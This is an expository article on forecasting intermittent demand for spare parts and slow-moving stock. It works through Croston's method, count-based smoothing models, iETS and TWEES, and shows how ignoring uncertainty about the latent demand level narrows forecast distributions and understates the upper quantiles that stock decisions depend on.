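# Bayesian state-space models for intermittent demand, and how ignoring uncertainty about the latent state narrows forecasts

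## Intermittent demand, hidden demand levels and forecast distributions

Intermittent demand occurs irregularly and is zero in many periods. Spare parts are the standard example. A workshop may go months without needing a particular valve and then need three at once. Slow-selling retail items behave similarly, and more of them do so as firms record sales daily instead of monthly. Each item brings in little revenue, but there are many of them. Such parts make up as much as 60 or 70% of the money tied up in stock in some industries, according to *Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (Boylan and Syntetos, 2021). Forecast errors matter because surplus parts become obsolete and a missing part can keep an aircraft on the ground.

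A forecaster of an item with intermittent demand can see past demand, which is zero in many periods, but not the current underlying rate of demand. Most methods estimate this hidden level by exponential smoothing, a running average that gives recent periods more weight, and then forecast as though the estimate were exact. Bayesian models keep a probability distribution over the hidden level and carry it into the forecast, which usually makes the forecast distribution wider.

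### Why stock decisions need an upper quantile

When a stock manager places a replenishment order, the stock in hand has to cover the lead-time demand, which is whatever customers ask for before the delivery arrives. A manager who wants to get through 95% of these waits without running out reorders when stock falls to the 95% quantile of lead-time demand, the smallest number that demand stays at or below with probability 0.95. *Order-statistic calculation, costs, and service in an (s,Q) inventory system* (1994) gives the rule in this form and adds that users often approximate the quantile with that of a normal distribution.

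Weighing costs also leads to a quantile. If a missing unit costs *b* and a leftover unit costs *h*, adding one more unit of stock is worthwhile as long as the chance of needing it, times *b*, exceeds the chance of not needing it, times *h*. The best stock level is therefore the quantile at level *b*/(*b* + *h*), which is again the 95% quantile if a shortage costs nineteen times as much as a leftover. Damato, Zambon and colleagues (2026), who present the software package and benchmark *fable.intermittent*, give this asymmetry of costs as the reason to forecast a whole distribution.

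Items with the same mean demand can have very different forecast distributions. *Count data and intermittent demand*, a textbook chapter, compares an item that sells one unit every ten weeks on average with an item that sells ten units at once every hundred weeks on average. Both average 0.1 units a week. If weeks are independent and the lead time is four weeks, mean lead-time demand is 0.4 units for both. For the first item, the 95% and 99% quantiles of lead-time demand are both 2. For the second, the 95% quantile is 0, because 96% of four-week periods pass without a sale, and the 99% quantile is 10.

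### Croston's method

Simple exponential smoothing computes each new estimate as α times the latest demand plus (1 − α) times the previous estimate, where the smoothing parameter α lies between 0 and 1. When demand is intermittent, the estimate falls during each run of zeros and jumps at each sale. Managers tend to reorder just after a sale, when the forecast is highest, so they order too much. John Croston described this bias in 1972 and proposed a remedy that commercial software still uses.

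His method splits the series into the sizes of the positive demands and the intervals between them, smooths each separately, and divides the smoothed size by the smoothed interval. Both estimates change only in periods with demand. For example, if demands over twelve months are 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 4, 0 and 0, the sizes are 2, 1 and 4, and the intervals, counted from the start of the record, are 3, 5 and 2. With α = 0.2 and the first size and interval as starting values, the sale in month 8 changes the size estimate to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8 and the interval estimate to 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4. The forecast is then 1.8/3.4, or 0.53 units a month. The table continues the calculation and compares it with simple smoothing of the raw series from the same starting forecast.

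| After month | Demand that month | Smoothed size | Smoothed interval | Croston's forecast | Simple smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.80 | 3.40 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 9 | 0 | 1.80 | 3.40 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 4 | 2.24 | 3.12 | 0.72 | 1.07 |
| 12 | 0 | 2.24 | 3.12 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Demand over the year averaged 0.58 units a month. After the sale of four units simple smoothing forecasts 1.07, and Croston's ratio 0.72.

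The ratio is also biased, because the average of 1/interval is larger than 1 divided by the average interval. The Syntetos-Boylan approximation corrects for this by multiplying the forecast by 1 − α/2, where α is the smoothing parameter for the intervals. Here, the correction reduces the forecast from 0.72 to 0.65. The Teunter-Syntetos-Babai method smooths the probability of demand instead of the interval and updates it in every period, including those with no demand, so the forecast declines when an item stops selling.

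The usual cut-offs for intermittence come from Syntetos, Boylan and Croston (2005). *On the categorization of demand patterns* compared the theoretical squared errors of simple smoothing, Croston's method and its corrected version, then tested the resulting rules on 3,000 series from the automotive industry. A series counts as intermittent if the mean interval between positive demands exceeds 1.32 periods, so roughly a quarter or more of periods have zero demand. If the squared coefficient of variation of the sizes (their variance divided by their squared mean) also exceeds 0.49, forecasters usually call the demand lumpy. The twelve-month series above has a mean interval of 3.3 and a squared coefficient of 0.29, so it is intermittent but not lumpy. The thresholds mark where one forecasting method becomes more accurate than another in theory, rather than any change in demand itself. In the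 multi-author survey *Forecasting* (2020), John Boylan cites a case study in which the rules still worked with inexact cut-offs.

### The hidden level as a latent state

Croston's method and its two variants forecast only the mean. *Multiplicative State-Space Models for Intermittent Time Series* (Svetunkov and Boylan, 2017) classes them as filters, which are procedures that turn past demand into a forecast without describing how demand arises. A filter alone does not give quantiles. A state-space model uses two equations to describe how demand arises. The observation equation gives the probability distribution of demand in a period for a given value of the hidden level, or latent state, and the state equation describes how that level changes from one period to the next. A model that follows Croston's split may have two latent states, one for the probability of demand and one for its size.

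Everything later depends on where the randomness enters. In the simplest model with one shock, the same random term ε drives both equations:

yₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + εₜ

ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + α εₜ

Here y is demand and ℓ is the level. Since εₜ equals yₜ − ℓₜ₋₁, the second equation becomes ℓₜ = α yₜ + (1 − α) ℓₜ₋₁, which is simple exponential smoothing. If α and the starting level are known, today's level can therefore be calculated exactly from the demands so far. For example, with α = 0.2, a starting level of 1 and demands of 0, 0 and 3, the level is 0.8, then 0.64, then 1.112.

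Now let the level have a shock of its own, η:

yₜ = ℓₜ + εₜ

ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + ηₜ

Each period adds one observation but two unknowns, the change in the level and the random variation in demand around it. A demand of 3 may reflect a higher level or just chance, and even a very long history cannot settle which, because the level keeps changing as the data come in. The remaining uncertainty about the level is called state uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty concerns fixed quantities such as α, the starting level or the variances of the shocks. It affects both kinds of model and shrinks as the history grows. Both kinds also allow the level to change in the future, but they differ in how precisely past demand determines the current level.

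The literature calls the two designs "single source of error" and "multiple source of error". Svetunkov and Boylan choose a single source for demand sizes, while acknowledging that the other form is possible. In their model, however, the potential size of demand keeps changing through periods without a sale, when nobody observes the shock. So the model can't recover the level exactly, because exact recovery needs an informative observation in every period.

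### Distributions for small counts

Normally distributed additive shocks allow negative and fractional demand, which matters little for an item that sells thousands of units but makes no sense for one that sells two a year. Models for slow-moving items therefore usually use a count distribution in the observation equation, with a mean that depends on the latent state. If demand yₜ follows a count distribution with mean ℓₜ₋₁, and the next level is α yₜ + (1 − α) ℓₜ₋₁, then past demand determines the level, as it does with normal shocks, unless the level also takes random steps of its own.

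The simplest choice is the Poisson distribution, which gives a demand of *k* units the probability e^(−λ) λ^k / k!, where λ is both the mean and the variance. Real demand often varies more than this distribution allows, which statisticians call overdispersion. The negative binomial distribution accommodates it with a second parameter. *Intermittent time series forecasting* (Damato, Rubattu and colleagues, 2026) uses a form whose variance equals the mean divided by a number *p* between 0 and 1. The negative binomial also arises when demand is Poisson with a mean that follows a gamma distribution.

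The choice of distribution makes a large difference to stock levels. With mean demand of 0.5 units a month, the 99% quantile is 3 units under a Poisson distribution and 6 under a negative binomial distribution with a variance of 1.5, although a month with no demand is also more likely under the negative binomial (76% against 61%). A forecaster who chooses the wrong distribution can thus understate the upper tail even when the level is known exactly. A comparison that changes both the distribution and the treatment of the latent state cannot separate their effects.

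The Poisson and negative binomial distributions each have a single peak. An item that usually sells nothing and otherwise sells six at a time needs a distribution with a second peak. A hurdle distribution can provide one because it models whether demand occurs separately from its size. Demand is zero with probability 1 − π. With probability π, it is 1 plus a draw from a count distribution, so any sale is at least one unit. The count distribution can be a Poisson, which gives the hurdle-shifted Poisson, or a negative binomial. Snyder, Ord and Beaumont (2012), in *Forecasting the intermittent demand for slow-moving inventories*, compared the Poisson, the negative binomial and the hurdle-shifted Poisson on monthly demand for 1,046 car parts. They concluded that stock planning needs distributions more flexible than the Poisson, with parameters that change over time.

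### Prior, posterior and predictive distribution

Bayesian statistics describes an unknown quantity with a probability distribution. The prior is this distribution before any data are observed. Reweighting each possible value by how probable the observed data would be if that value were true gives the posterior.

Suppose that monthly demand for a part is Poisson with a mean of either 0.1 or 0.5 units, each with a prior probability of one half. Five months then pass without a sale. The probability of five zeros is e^(−0.5), or 0.61, if the mean is 0.1, and e^(−2.5), or 0.08, if it is 0.5. Dividing each by their sum gives posterior probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The higher mean is now unlikely but still possible. This is typical of intermittent series because a single zero is weak evidence about the underlying level.

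The predictive distribution of next month's demand averages the two Poisson distributions with these weights, which gives a 1.5% chance of two or more units. A plug-in forecast treats the posterior mean of the level, 0.148, as the true level and gives a 1.0% chance. The 99% quantile is therefore 2 under the predictive distribution but 1 under the plug-in forecast.

Real models work with a continuum of possible levels, so the weighted average becomes an integral:

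p(future demand | past demand) = ∫ p(future demand | ℓ) p(ℓ | past demand) dℓ

The forecast also averages over any unknown parameters. For lead-time demand, the average must be taken jointly over all periods of the lead time, because a higher-than-expected level raises demand in every period. Damato, Azzimonti and Corani (2025), in *Intermittent time series forecasting with Gaussian Processes and Tweedie likelihood*, review the well-known probabilistic models for intermittent demand and observe that these models use a point estimate of the latent state and ignore its uncertainty.

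### Quantile loss and coverage

To judge a forecast of an upper quantile, researchers mostly use the quantile loss. For level *q*, forecast ŷ and actual demand *y*, it is

q (y − ŷ) if y ≥ ŷ, and (1 − q)(ŷ − y) if y < ŷ.

Suppose the 95% quantile forecast is 2. A demand of 5 then gives a loss of 0.95 × 3 = 2.85, and a demand of 0 gives a loss of 0.05 × 2 = 0.10. The loss per unit is 19 times as high when demand is above the forecast as when it is below, the same ratio of shortage cost to leftover cost that made the 95% quantile the right stock level. Reporting the true quantile gives the lowest loss on average. Scores from different papers are seldom directly comparable. The 2025 paper by Damato and colleagues doubles the loss and divides it by the loss that the quantiles of the training data achieve on that same data, whereas the *fable.intermittent* benchmark does not double the loss and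 divides it by the error of a naive forecast.

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecast interval or at or below a forecast quantile. Over many forecasts, a good 95% quantile should have coverage near 95%, and a lower figure suggests that the forecast distribution is too narrow or too low. With intermittent demand, coverage can reveal a forecast that is too narrow only at quantile levels above the share of zeros. If an item has no demand in 90% of months, for example, its true median and 80% quantile are both 0. Demand cannot be negative, so any sensible quantile forecast is at least 0, and every month without demand falls at or below it. The median forecast therefore has coverage of at least 90%, however good it is. Damato and colleagues observed this floor in spare-parts data from the Royal Air Force, where the median series is 90% zeros and coverage was too high at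 all but the highest quantiles.

Even there, an exact match may be impossible, as *Predicting the Number of Future Events* (2020) points out for discrete outcomes in general. Poisson demand with a mean of 0.5 is at most 1 in 91% of months and at most 2 in 98.6%, so no whole-number upper limit covers exactly 95%.

Overall coverage close to its target can also hide opposite errors for zeros and positive counts. *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict* (2024) reports that prediction intervals for conflict deaths from several methods had about the right total coverage, but covered the zeros far too often and the positive counts too rarely. Some of this imbalance arises even when the forecast is a perfect upper quantile. For the item with 90% zeros, a perfect 95% quantile covers every month without demand and therefore only half of the months with demand. A manager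 who looks only at the months with demand would see a service level of 50%. Boylan and Syntetos therefore distinguish between the service level over all replenishment cycles and the service level over cycles with some demand.

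## Smoothing models that fix the level at a single estimate

Croston's method forecasts the mean, but a stock manager needs a quantile. Quantiles could be read from a probability model under which Croston's forecasts would be correct. Shenstone and Hyndman (2005), in *Stochastic models underlying Croston's method for intermittent demand forecasting*, looked for one and concluded that any such model conflicts with the basic properties of intermittent demand, in particular because it would have to allow negative demand. They added that forecasts and intervals from these unrealistic models may still be useful.

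Svetunkov and Boylan point out that the result depends on an additive error. Later work avoids this by using a count distribution with a smoothed mean, or by multiplying the level by a positive random term. In both cases the forecast starts from a single estimate of the current level.

### Count distributions with a smoothed mean

Snyder, Ord and Beaumont (2010), in *Forecasting the Intermittent Demand for Slow-Moving Items*, the working paper behind their 2012 article, give demand in month *t* a count distribution with mean μₜ. The mean follows one of three rules:

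- static: μₜ = μₜ₋₁
- undamped: μₜ = (1 − α) μₜ₋₁ + α yₜ₋₁
- damped: μₜ = c + φ μₜ₋₁ + α yₜ₋₁, with φ + α < 1

The undamped rule is simple exponential smoothing. The damped rule pulls the mean back towards a long-run value, c/(1 − φ − α).

Their negative binomial model needs only this one smoothed process. It gives a demand of *y* units the probability

Γ(aₜ + y) / (Γ(aₜ) y!) × (b/(1 + b))^aₜ × (1/(1 + b))^y, with aₜ = b μₜ,

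where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The constant *b* sets the overdispersion, since the variance is always 1 + 1/*b* times the mean. A higher mean therefore makes zeros rarer and large demands more likely at the same time.

The hurdle-shifted Poisson model adds a second smoothed process for the probability of demand, pₜ = (1 − α) pₜ₋₁ + α xₜ₋₁ in the undamped case, where xₜ₋₁ is 1 if the previous month had demand and 0 otherwise. The Poisson part then has mean λₜ = μₜ/pₜ − 1. Snyder and his co-authors use the same α for both processes to save parameters, which also keeps λₜ from going negative because demand is never smaller than *x*. In *fable.intermittent*, Damato and colleagues give occurrence and demand size separate smoothing parameters, and the size process changes only when a sale occurs.

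Fitting means choosing the parameters and starting level that make the observed demands most probable. Given those values, past demand determines every μₜ, so the likelihood is a product of one-step probabilities:

p(y₁, …, yₙ | μ₁, θ) = p(y₁ | μ₁, θ) × p(y₂ | μ₂, θ) × … × p(yₙ | μₙ, θ)

Here θ stands for the remaining parameters. Take Poisson demands of 0, 0 and 3 with a starting level of 1 and α = 0.2. The means are 1, 0.8 and 0.64, the probabilities of the observed demands are 0.37, 0.45 and 0.023, and the likelihood is their product, 0.0038. With α = 0 the mean stays at 1 and the likelihood is 0.0083, so a constant level fits these three months better. An optimiser repeats this calculation for many trial values. If the level had its own shock, each factor in the likelihood would be an average over possible levels, which is much harder to compute.

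### The car-parts study

The study used 51 months of demand for parts from a US car manufacturer. Snyder and his co-authors fitted each model to the first 45 months and held out the last six. They kept 1,046 of the 2,509 complete series, those with at least ten months of positive demand and some demand in both the first and the last 15 months. Positive demands in these series came 2.5 months apart on average, and the variance of positive demand averaged 1.9 times its mean.

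They scored whole forecast distributions with the log score and the ranked probability score. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual demand. The ranked probability score sums, over all counts, the squared difference between the cumulative distributions of the forecast and the actual outcome. The table gives percentage improvements over a static Poisson model. Lead-time demand is the total over the six held-out months.

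| Model | Log score, one month ahead | Ranked probability score, one month ahead | Ranked probability score, lead-time demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static hurdle-shifted Poisson | 12.0 | 9.5 | 1.7 |
| Static negative binomial | 14.5 | 13.7 | 11.1 |
| Damped Poisson | 10.9 | 16.7 | 33.0 |
| Damped hurdle-shifted Poisson | 16.9 | 21.8 | 34.1 |
| Damped negative binomial | 20.5 | 25.7 | 41.6 |
| Undamped Poisson | 10.2 | 18.4 | 38.2 |
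| Undamped hurdle-shifted Poisson | 17.2 | 22.7 | 37.1 |
| Undamped negative binomial | 20.1 | 26.9 | 44.2 |
| Croston with count distributions | 15.8 | 18.5 | 28.2 |
| Harvey-Fernandes | 16.0 | 24.9 | 43.9 |

The negative binomial with a moving mean did best on every measure in the table, and its damped and undamped versions performed similarly. For the log score one month ahead, replacing the Poisson with a negative binomial helped more (14.5%) than letting the Poisson mean move (about 10%). For lead-time demand, the moving mean helped more (33 to 38%) than the negative binomial alone (11.1%), because an error in the level repeats in every month of the lead time.

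Snyder and colleagues also computed a score based on absolute errors of point forecasts. On that measure, the best one-month forecast was zero for every part, which would leave the firm with no safety stock.

They also tried choosing a model for each series with the Akaike information criterion, which measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters. This selected a static model for about 60% of the parts, but the forecasts were worse than those from using the damped negative binomial for every part (18.6% against 20.5% on the log score). Forty-five months of sparse data are often not enough to show whether the level is changing.

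The study uses data from one company, and its selection rule removed the slowest parts as well as those that had stopped selling. It also provides little evidence of how much fixing the level worsens forecasts. The Harvey-Fernandes method, an early Bayesian model, keeps a distribution over the level, and it almost matched the best model on lead-time demand. However, its smoothing weight also determines its overdispersion, while the unrestricted negative binomial has a separate parameter for each, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of fixing the level from the effect of the extra parameter.

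### iETS and the probability of a sale

Svetunkov and Boylan (2023), in *iETS*, use multiplication instead of a count distribution. Their intermittent exponential smoothing model writes demand as yₜ = oₜ zₜ, where *o* is 1 if a sale occurs and 0 if not, and *z* is the potential size of demand:

zₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ (1 + εₜ)

ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ (1 + α εₜ)

The term 1 + ε follows a positive distribution such as the log-normal or gamma, so demand sizes stay above zero. When the probability of a sale is 1 in every period, the model becomes ordinary exponential smoothing with multiplicative errors. A forecaster can therefore use an information criterion to decide whether to include the intermittent part for a series, without sorting items into categories first.

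The two authors object that the models of Snyder and his co-authors are filters, because they smooth the mean without a rationale for how it evolves, which makes it harder to add trends and explanatory variables. This objection applies more to extending the models than to forecasting with them, because the product of their one-step count distributions is a complete probability distribution for the series, from which one can calculate quantiles.

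The new element in iETS is the treatment of occurrence. Svetunkov (2026), in *oes()*, the documentation of the function that fits this part in the R package *smooth*, writes the probability of a sale as a/(a + b), where *a* and *b* can each follow a smoothing model. Restrictions on them give five versions:

- fixed: both are constant, and the estimated probability is the share of periods with demand
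- odds ratio: *b* is 1, and the model smooths the odds of a sale
- inverse odds ratio: *a* is 1, and the model smooths the odds against a sale
- direct: *a* and *b* sum to 1, and the model smooths the probability itself
- general: both vary freely

The middle three react differently to the same news. Suppose that the current probability is 0.2 and the smoothing parameter is 0.1.

| Version | Probability after a sale | Probability after a period without one |
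|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio | 0.310 | 0.195 |
| Inverse odds ratio | 0.215 | 0.192 |
| Direct | 0.280 | 0.180 |

The odds-ratio update first computes u = (1 + o − p)/2, which is 0.9 after a sale. The relative error is then u/(1 − u) − 1 = 8, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × (1 + 0.1 × 8) = 0.45, a probability of 0.31. The inverse version uses (1 − u)/u − 1 as the relative error and applies it to the odds against a sale.

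According to Svetunkov and Boylan, the inverse version suits demand that is building up, and Croston's method estimates it adequately if the probability changes little between sales. The direct version underlies the Teunter-Syntetos-Babai method and suits items whose demand is dying out. *om()* (Svetunkov, 2026) describes a newer function that also allows regression or autoregressive models for the probability.

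In the likelihood, each period with a sale contributes the probability of a sale times the density of its size, and each period without one contributes the probability of no sale. The potential size keeps changing between sales, so one update has to account for several periods of change. This biases the estimated smoothing parameter for sizes upwards. Croston's method and its Teunter-Syntetos-Babai variant have the same problem.

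Since *z* is continuous, its quantiles are fractions. In one example, Svetunkov simulates a product that is becoming obsolete and obtains a 95% upper bound of 1.21 units for total demand over five months, which he rounds up to 2. For a single period, the rounded-up quantile equals the quantile of rounded-up demand. This does not hold for a total over several periods, because two sales of 0.4 units add up to 2 if each is rounded up first, but to 1 if only their total is rounded up. Rounding a lead-time total can therefore give less stock than a model in which customers buy whole units.

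### TWEES

Damato and his co-authors propose TWEES, an exponential smoothing model based on the Tweedie distribution, which gives zero a positive probability and is continuous over positive amounts. The distribution's variance is φ μ^ρ, where μ is the mean, φ the dispersion and ρ a power that the model restricts to between 1.2 and 1.8.

Like the hurdle-shifted Poisson, TWEES has two smoothed processes:

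μₜ = α₁ yₜ₋₁ + θ₁ ȳ + (1 − α₁ − θ₁) μₜ₋₁

πₜ = α₂ oₜ₋₁ + θ₂ ō + (1 − α₂ − θ₂) πₜ₋₁

Here ȳ is average demand over the history and ō is the share of periods with a sale. The parameters θ₁ and θ₂ pull the two processes back towards these averages. The model then sets the dispersion so that the Tweedie probability of zero equals 1 − πₜ:

φₜ = μₜ^(2−ρ) / ((2 − ρ) × (−log(1 − πₜ)))

With a mean of 0.5 units and ρ = 1.5, a sale probability of 0.2 gives a φ of 6.3 and a variance of 2.24. If the probability rises to 0.4 and the mean stays the same, sales are more frequent but smaller, φ falls to 2.8 and the variance falls to 0.98. The negative binomial model cannot distinguish these cases because its mean determines the probability of zero. In preliminary experiments, TWEES forecast better than a Tweedie model with only the mean process. TWEES was also among the most accurate methods in its developers'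 benchmark.

TWEES has seven parameters: ρ, two starting values and four smoothing parameters. Maximising the likelihood gives joint estimates of all seven, which are then treated as known.

### From the fitted model to lead-time demand

All these models produce a lead-time forecast in much the same way. Snyder and his co-authors illustrate the method by applying an undamped Poisson model to a part with 55 months of history.

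1. Maximise the likelihood. Here the estimate of α is 0.1.
2. Fix the parameters and run the recursion through the history to obtain the latest level, which is 0.75 units for month 56.
3. Draw a demand for month 56 from a Poisson distribution with mean 0.75. Suppose the draw is 0.
4. Update the level as if this demand had occurred: 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.675. Draw month 57 from a Poisson distribution with that mean. A draw of 2 moves the level to 0.8075, from which the demand for month 58 follows.
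5. Add up the demands along the path, repeat many times (100,000 in their study), and read the quantiles from the simulated totals.

Step 4 affects the forecast even over three months. If the level stayed at 0.75, total demand would be Poisson with a mean and variance of 2.25. Feeding each draw back into the level leaves the mean unchanged but raises the variance to 2.74, because high demand in month 56 raises expected demand in months 57 and 58. The 95% quantile stays at 5 units, while the 99% quantile rises from 6 to 7.

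The manager in the example can also use these paths for other stock rules. Suppose an order placed at the start of month 56 arrives at the start of month 58, and the manager wants to meet at least 90% of month 58's expected demand from stock. With a trial stock of 2.25 units, the path above leaves 0.25 units for month 58, when demand is one unit. A solver raises the trial stock until average sales over all paths reach 90% of average demand.

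In long simulations from undamped count models, the level shrinks after each month without demand, and every path eventually gets stuck at zero. The chance that a Poisson item never sells again is e^(−μ/α), where μ is the current level. That is 0.06% for the part above, but 37% for a part with a level of 0.1 and the same α. Akram, Hyndman and Ord (2009), in *Exponential smoothing and non-negative data*, prove that a class of smoothing models with multiplicative errors collapses in a similar way. They also show that some other common models have infinite forecast variance beyond a certain horizon. Damped count models avoid getting stuck at zero, but they need another parameter.

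### Randomness that the simulation includes and omits

The simulated paths include two kinds of randomness. One is observation noise, the variation of demand around its mean in each period. The other is future movement of the level, which arises because each simulated demand changes the next mean. Every path nevertheless starts from the same level and uses the same parameters. The simulation therefore omits:

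- Error in the smoothing parameters. In Svetunkov's obsolescence example, 45 months of data give an estimate of 0.10 for α, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.29. The interval runs from a level that never moves to one that reacts strongly to each sale.
- Error in the starting level. Its weight in the current level after *n* periods is (1 − α)ⁿ. After 45 months this is under 1% if α is 0.1 but 40% if α is 0.02, so the starting value matters most for items whose level seems stable.
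- Error in the dispersion, meaning *b* in the negative binomial, the variance of ε in iETS or ρ in TWEES. Large demands carry most of the information about it, and a sparse series has few of them.
- Error in the current level, if the true level has a shock of its own.

Leaving out the error in the current level does less harm when all shocks are normal than when the data are counts. With normal shocks, a single-shock model still gives the right forecast distribution once the history is long, because the variance of its one-step errors already includes the uncertainty about the level. For counts, a Poisson distribution cannot absorb the extra variation, and the negative binomial can do so only through the constant *b*. Snyder and his co-authors cite a 2008 comparison by Feigin and others, restricted to stationary series, which found count models with two sources of error more flexible than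 those with one, but no such advantage for normal data.

Some current software can add parameter uncertainty. In the *smooth* package, the function reapply() draws new parameter values and reruns the model through the history with each draw, so the current level also differs between draws. The function reforecast() then simulates future demand from each version and can return lead-time totals (Svetunkov, *reapply*, 2026). The spread of the draws comes from the covariance matrix of the estimates, which the package calculates from the curvature of the likelihood or by refitting the model to resampled series (R-bloggers, *Methods for the smooth functions in R*, 2024).

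The R package *tscount*, by Liboschik, Fokianos and Fried, fits Poisson and negative binomial models whose mean depends on past demand and past means, a class that includes the damped recursion above. By default, its forecasts ignore estimation error. The R Project's *Predicts Method for Time Series of Counts Following Generalised Linear Models* describes two alternatives. One refits the model to series simulated from the original fit and forecasts with the resulting parameters. The other draws the parameters of the mean equation from a normal distribution but leaves the dispersion fixed. According to the same page, the correction matters most for short series. Many intermittent items have only a few years of monthly data with a handful of sales.

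In both packages each parameter draw still implies exactly one current level, so a shock specific to the level stays outside the forecast.

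## Why a fixed level makes the forecast too narrow

Every forecast in the previous section starts from one estimate of the current level and leaves out the chance that this estimate is wrong. The law of total variance gives the size of the omission. If λ is the unknown mean demand per period and Y is future demand, then

Var(Y | past demand) = E[Var(Y | λ)] + Var(E[Y | λ])

where the outer expectation and the outer variance run over the posterior distribution of λ. The first term is the average observation variance, which would remain even for a forecaster who knew λ. The second term is the variance of the uncertain mean. A plug-in forecast puts a single value in place of the posterior, and a single value has no variance, so the second term drops out.

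The part from the first section had a mean demand of either 0.1 or 0.5 units a month, with posterior probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 after five months without a sale. With Poisson demand, the first term equals the posterior mean, 0.148. The second term is 0.88 × 0.12 × (0.5 − 0.1)², or 0.017. The plug-in variance is therefore about 10% too low for a forecast one month ahead.

Applying the law twice separates the sources of uncertainty further, as Chaudhuri, Dustin and Clarke (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification Via the Posterior Predictive Variance*, show for several standard models. For a model with a current level ℓ and fixed parameters θ, such as the smoothing parameter and the starting level, the expansion is

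Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | ℓ, θ)] + E[Var(E[Y | ℓ, θ] | θ)] + Var(E[Y | θ])

with everything conditional on past demand. The three terms are observation variance, state uncertainty and parameter uncertainty. In a model with a single shock, θ and the past demands determine ℓ, so the middle term is zero. Drawing new parameter values, as the *smooth* package can, restores only the last term. Conditioning on ℓ before θ would change the sizes of the last two terms, though not the total, so there is no unique way to divide the extra variance between state and parameters.

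### Three units sold in twelve months

Suppose a part sold three units in the last twelve months and a replenishment order takes six months to arrive. Suppose also that demand is Poisson with a constant but unknown rate λ. The plug-in estimate of λ is 3/12 = 0.25 units a month, so the plug-in forecast of lead-time demand is a Poisson distribution with mean and variance both equal to 1.5.

The Bayesian forecast needs a prior for λ, and a gamma distribution is convenient because the posterior is then also a gamma distribution. A Gamma(*a*, *b*) distribution has a density proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ), a mean of *a*/*b* and a variance of *a*/*b*². The probability of selling *s* units in *n* months is proportional to λ^s e^(−nλ). Multiplying the two gives a posterior of Gamma(*a* + *s*, *b* + *n*), so the prior has the same effect as *a* extra units sold in *b* extra months. Setting *a* and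 *b* to zero gives a posterior of Gamma(3, 12). Its mean is 0.25, the same as the plug-in estimate, so any difference between the two forecasts comes from the uncertainty about λ. That uncertainty is large, with 90% of the posterior probability between 0.07 and 0.52 units a month.

The two variance terms for six months of demand are:

- average observation variance: 6 × 0.25 = 1.5
- variance of the uncertain mean: 6² × 3/12² = 0.75

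The total is 2.25. Averaging the Poisson distribution over the posterior gives a negative binomial distribution with this variance, in which the probability of *k* units is

Γ(3 + k) / (Γ(3) k!) × (12/18)³ × (6/18)^k.

| Demand in six months | Plug-in forecast (Poisson) | Predictive distribution (negative binomial) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.3% | 29.6% |
| 1 | 33.5% | 29.6% |
| 2 | 25.1% | 19.8% |
| 3 | 12.6% | 11.0% |
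| 4 | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| 6 or more | 0.45% | 2.0% |

Accounting for uncertainty about the level moves probability from the middle of the distribution to both ends. A manager who holds five units and relies on the plug-in forecast expects to run out in about one lead time in 220, but the probability under the predictive distribution is one in 51.

The higher probability of zero is a general result. The chance of no demand over *L* periods is e^(−Lλ), a convex function of λ, so its average over the posterior exceeds its value at the posterior mean. Anderson, Ho-Nguyen and Radchenko (2025), in *Poisson Inventory Models with Many Items*, point out that a plug-in forecast consistently understates the probability of both zero and high demand.

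For *s* units sold in *n* months, the posterior Gamma(*s*, *n*) gives lead-time demand a mean of *Ls*/*n* and a variance of

Ls/n + L²s/n² = (Ls/n) × (1 + L/n).

The predictive variance is thus 1 + *L*/*n* times the plug-in variance. Here the factor is 1 + 6/12 = 1.5. With an informative gamma prior, *n* becomes *b* + *n*, and for one period the factor agrees with Chaudhuri and colleagues' result for the Poisson case.

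The factor depends on the length of the lead time relative to that of the history, not on the number of units sold. A part that sold 300 units in the year would have the same ratio of 1.5. Fewer sales make the rate less certain relative to its size, but they also make Poisson demand more variable relative to its mean, and the two effects cancel.

### A history without any sales

Suppose the part sold nothing in the twelve months. The plug-in rate is then zero, so every quantile of the forecast is zero and the forecast gives any future demand a probability of zero. The factor 1 + *L*/*n* doesn't widen the forecast because it multiplies a variance of zero. The prior from the last example also fails. It gives a posterior of Gamma(0, 12), which is not a proper distribution because its density has infinite area near zero.

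With any proper posterior, the forecast gives future demand a positive probability. How large that probability is depends on the prior:

| Prior for the monthly rate | Posterior | Chance of a sale in six months | 95% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, Gamma(1, 0) | Gamma(1, 12) | 33% | 2 | 4 |
| Gamma(0.5, 0) | Gamma(0.5, 12) | 18% | 1 | 3 |
| Gamma(0.5, 5), with a mean of 0.1 | Gamma(0.5, 17) | 14% | 1 | 2 |

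The first two priors are common defaults, yet they give chances of a sale that differ by nearly a factor of two. Twelve zeros rule out high rates but do little to distinguish a rate of 0.01 a month from one of 0.05.

Other items can supply the missing information. Anderson and colleagues use empirical Bayes, which estimates the prior from the sales of many items. They argue that an item with no observed demand probably has a rate above zero, just as the item with the highest observed demand probably had some luck. Herbert Robbins's formula estimates the rate when demand is Poisson. If *f*(*k*) is the share of items that sold *k* units, the posterior mean for an item that sold *k* is (*k* + 1) *f*(*k* + 1)/*f*(*k*). For example, if 400 items sold nothing last year and 200 sold one unit, the estimated rate for an item without sales is 200/400, or 0.5 units a year.

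Robbins's formula gives only a mean. Putting that mean into a Poisson distribution produces another plug-in forecast, which has the right centre but too little spread.

### One error repeated over the lead time

In the worked example, *L* multiplies the observation variance, but *L*² multiplies the variance of the rate. *On the Calculation of Safety Stocks when Demand is Forecasted* (Prak, Teunter and Syntetos, 2017) derives the same result for any independent demands with a constant mean μ and variance σ², so it does not depend on Poisson demand or on priors.

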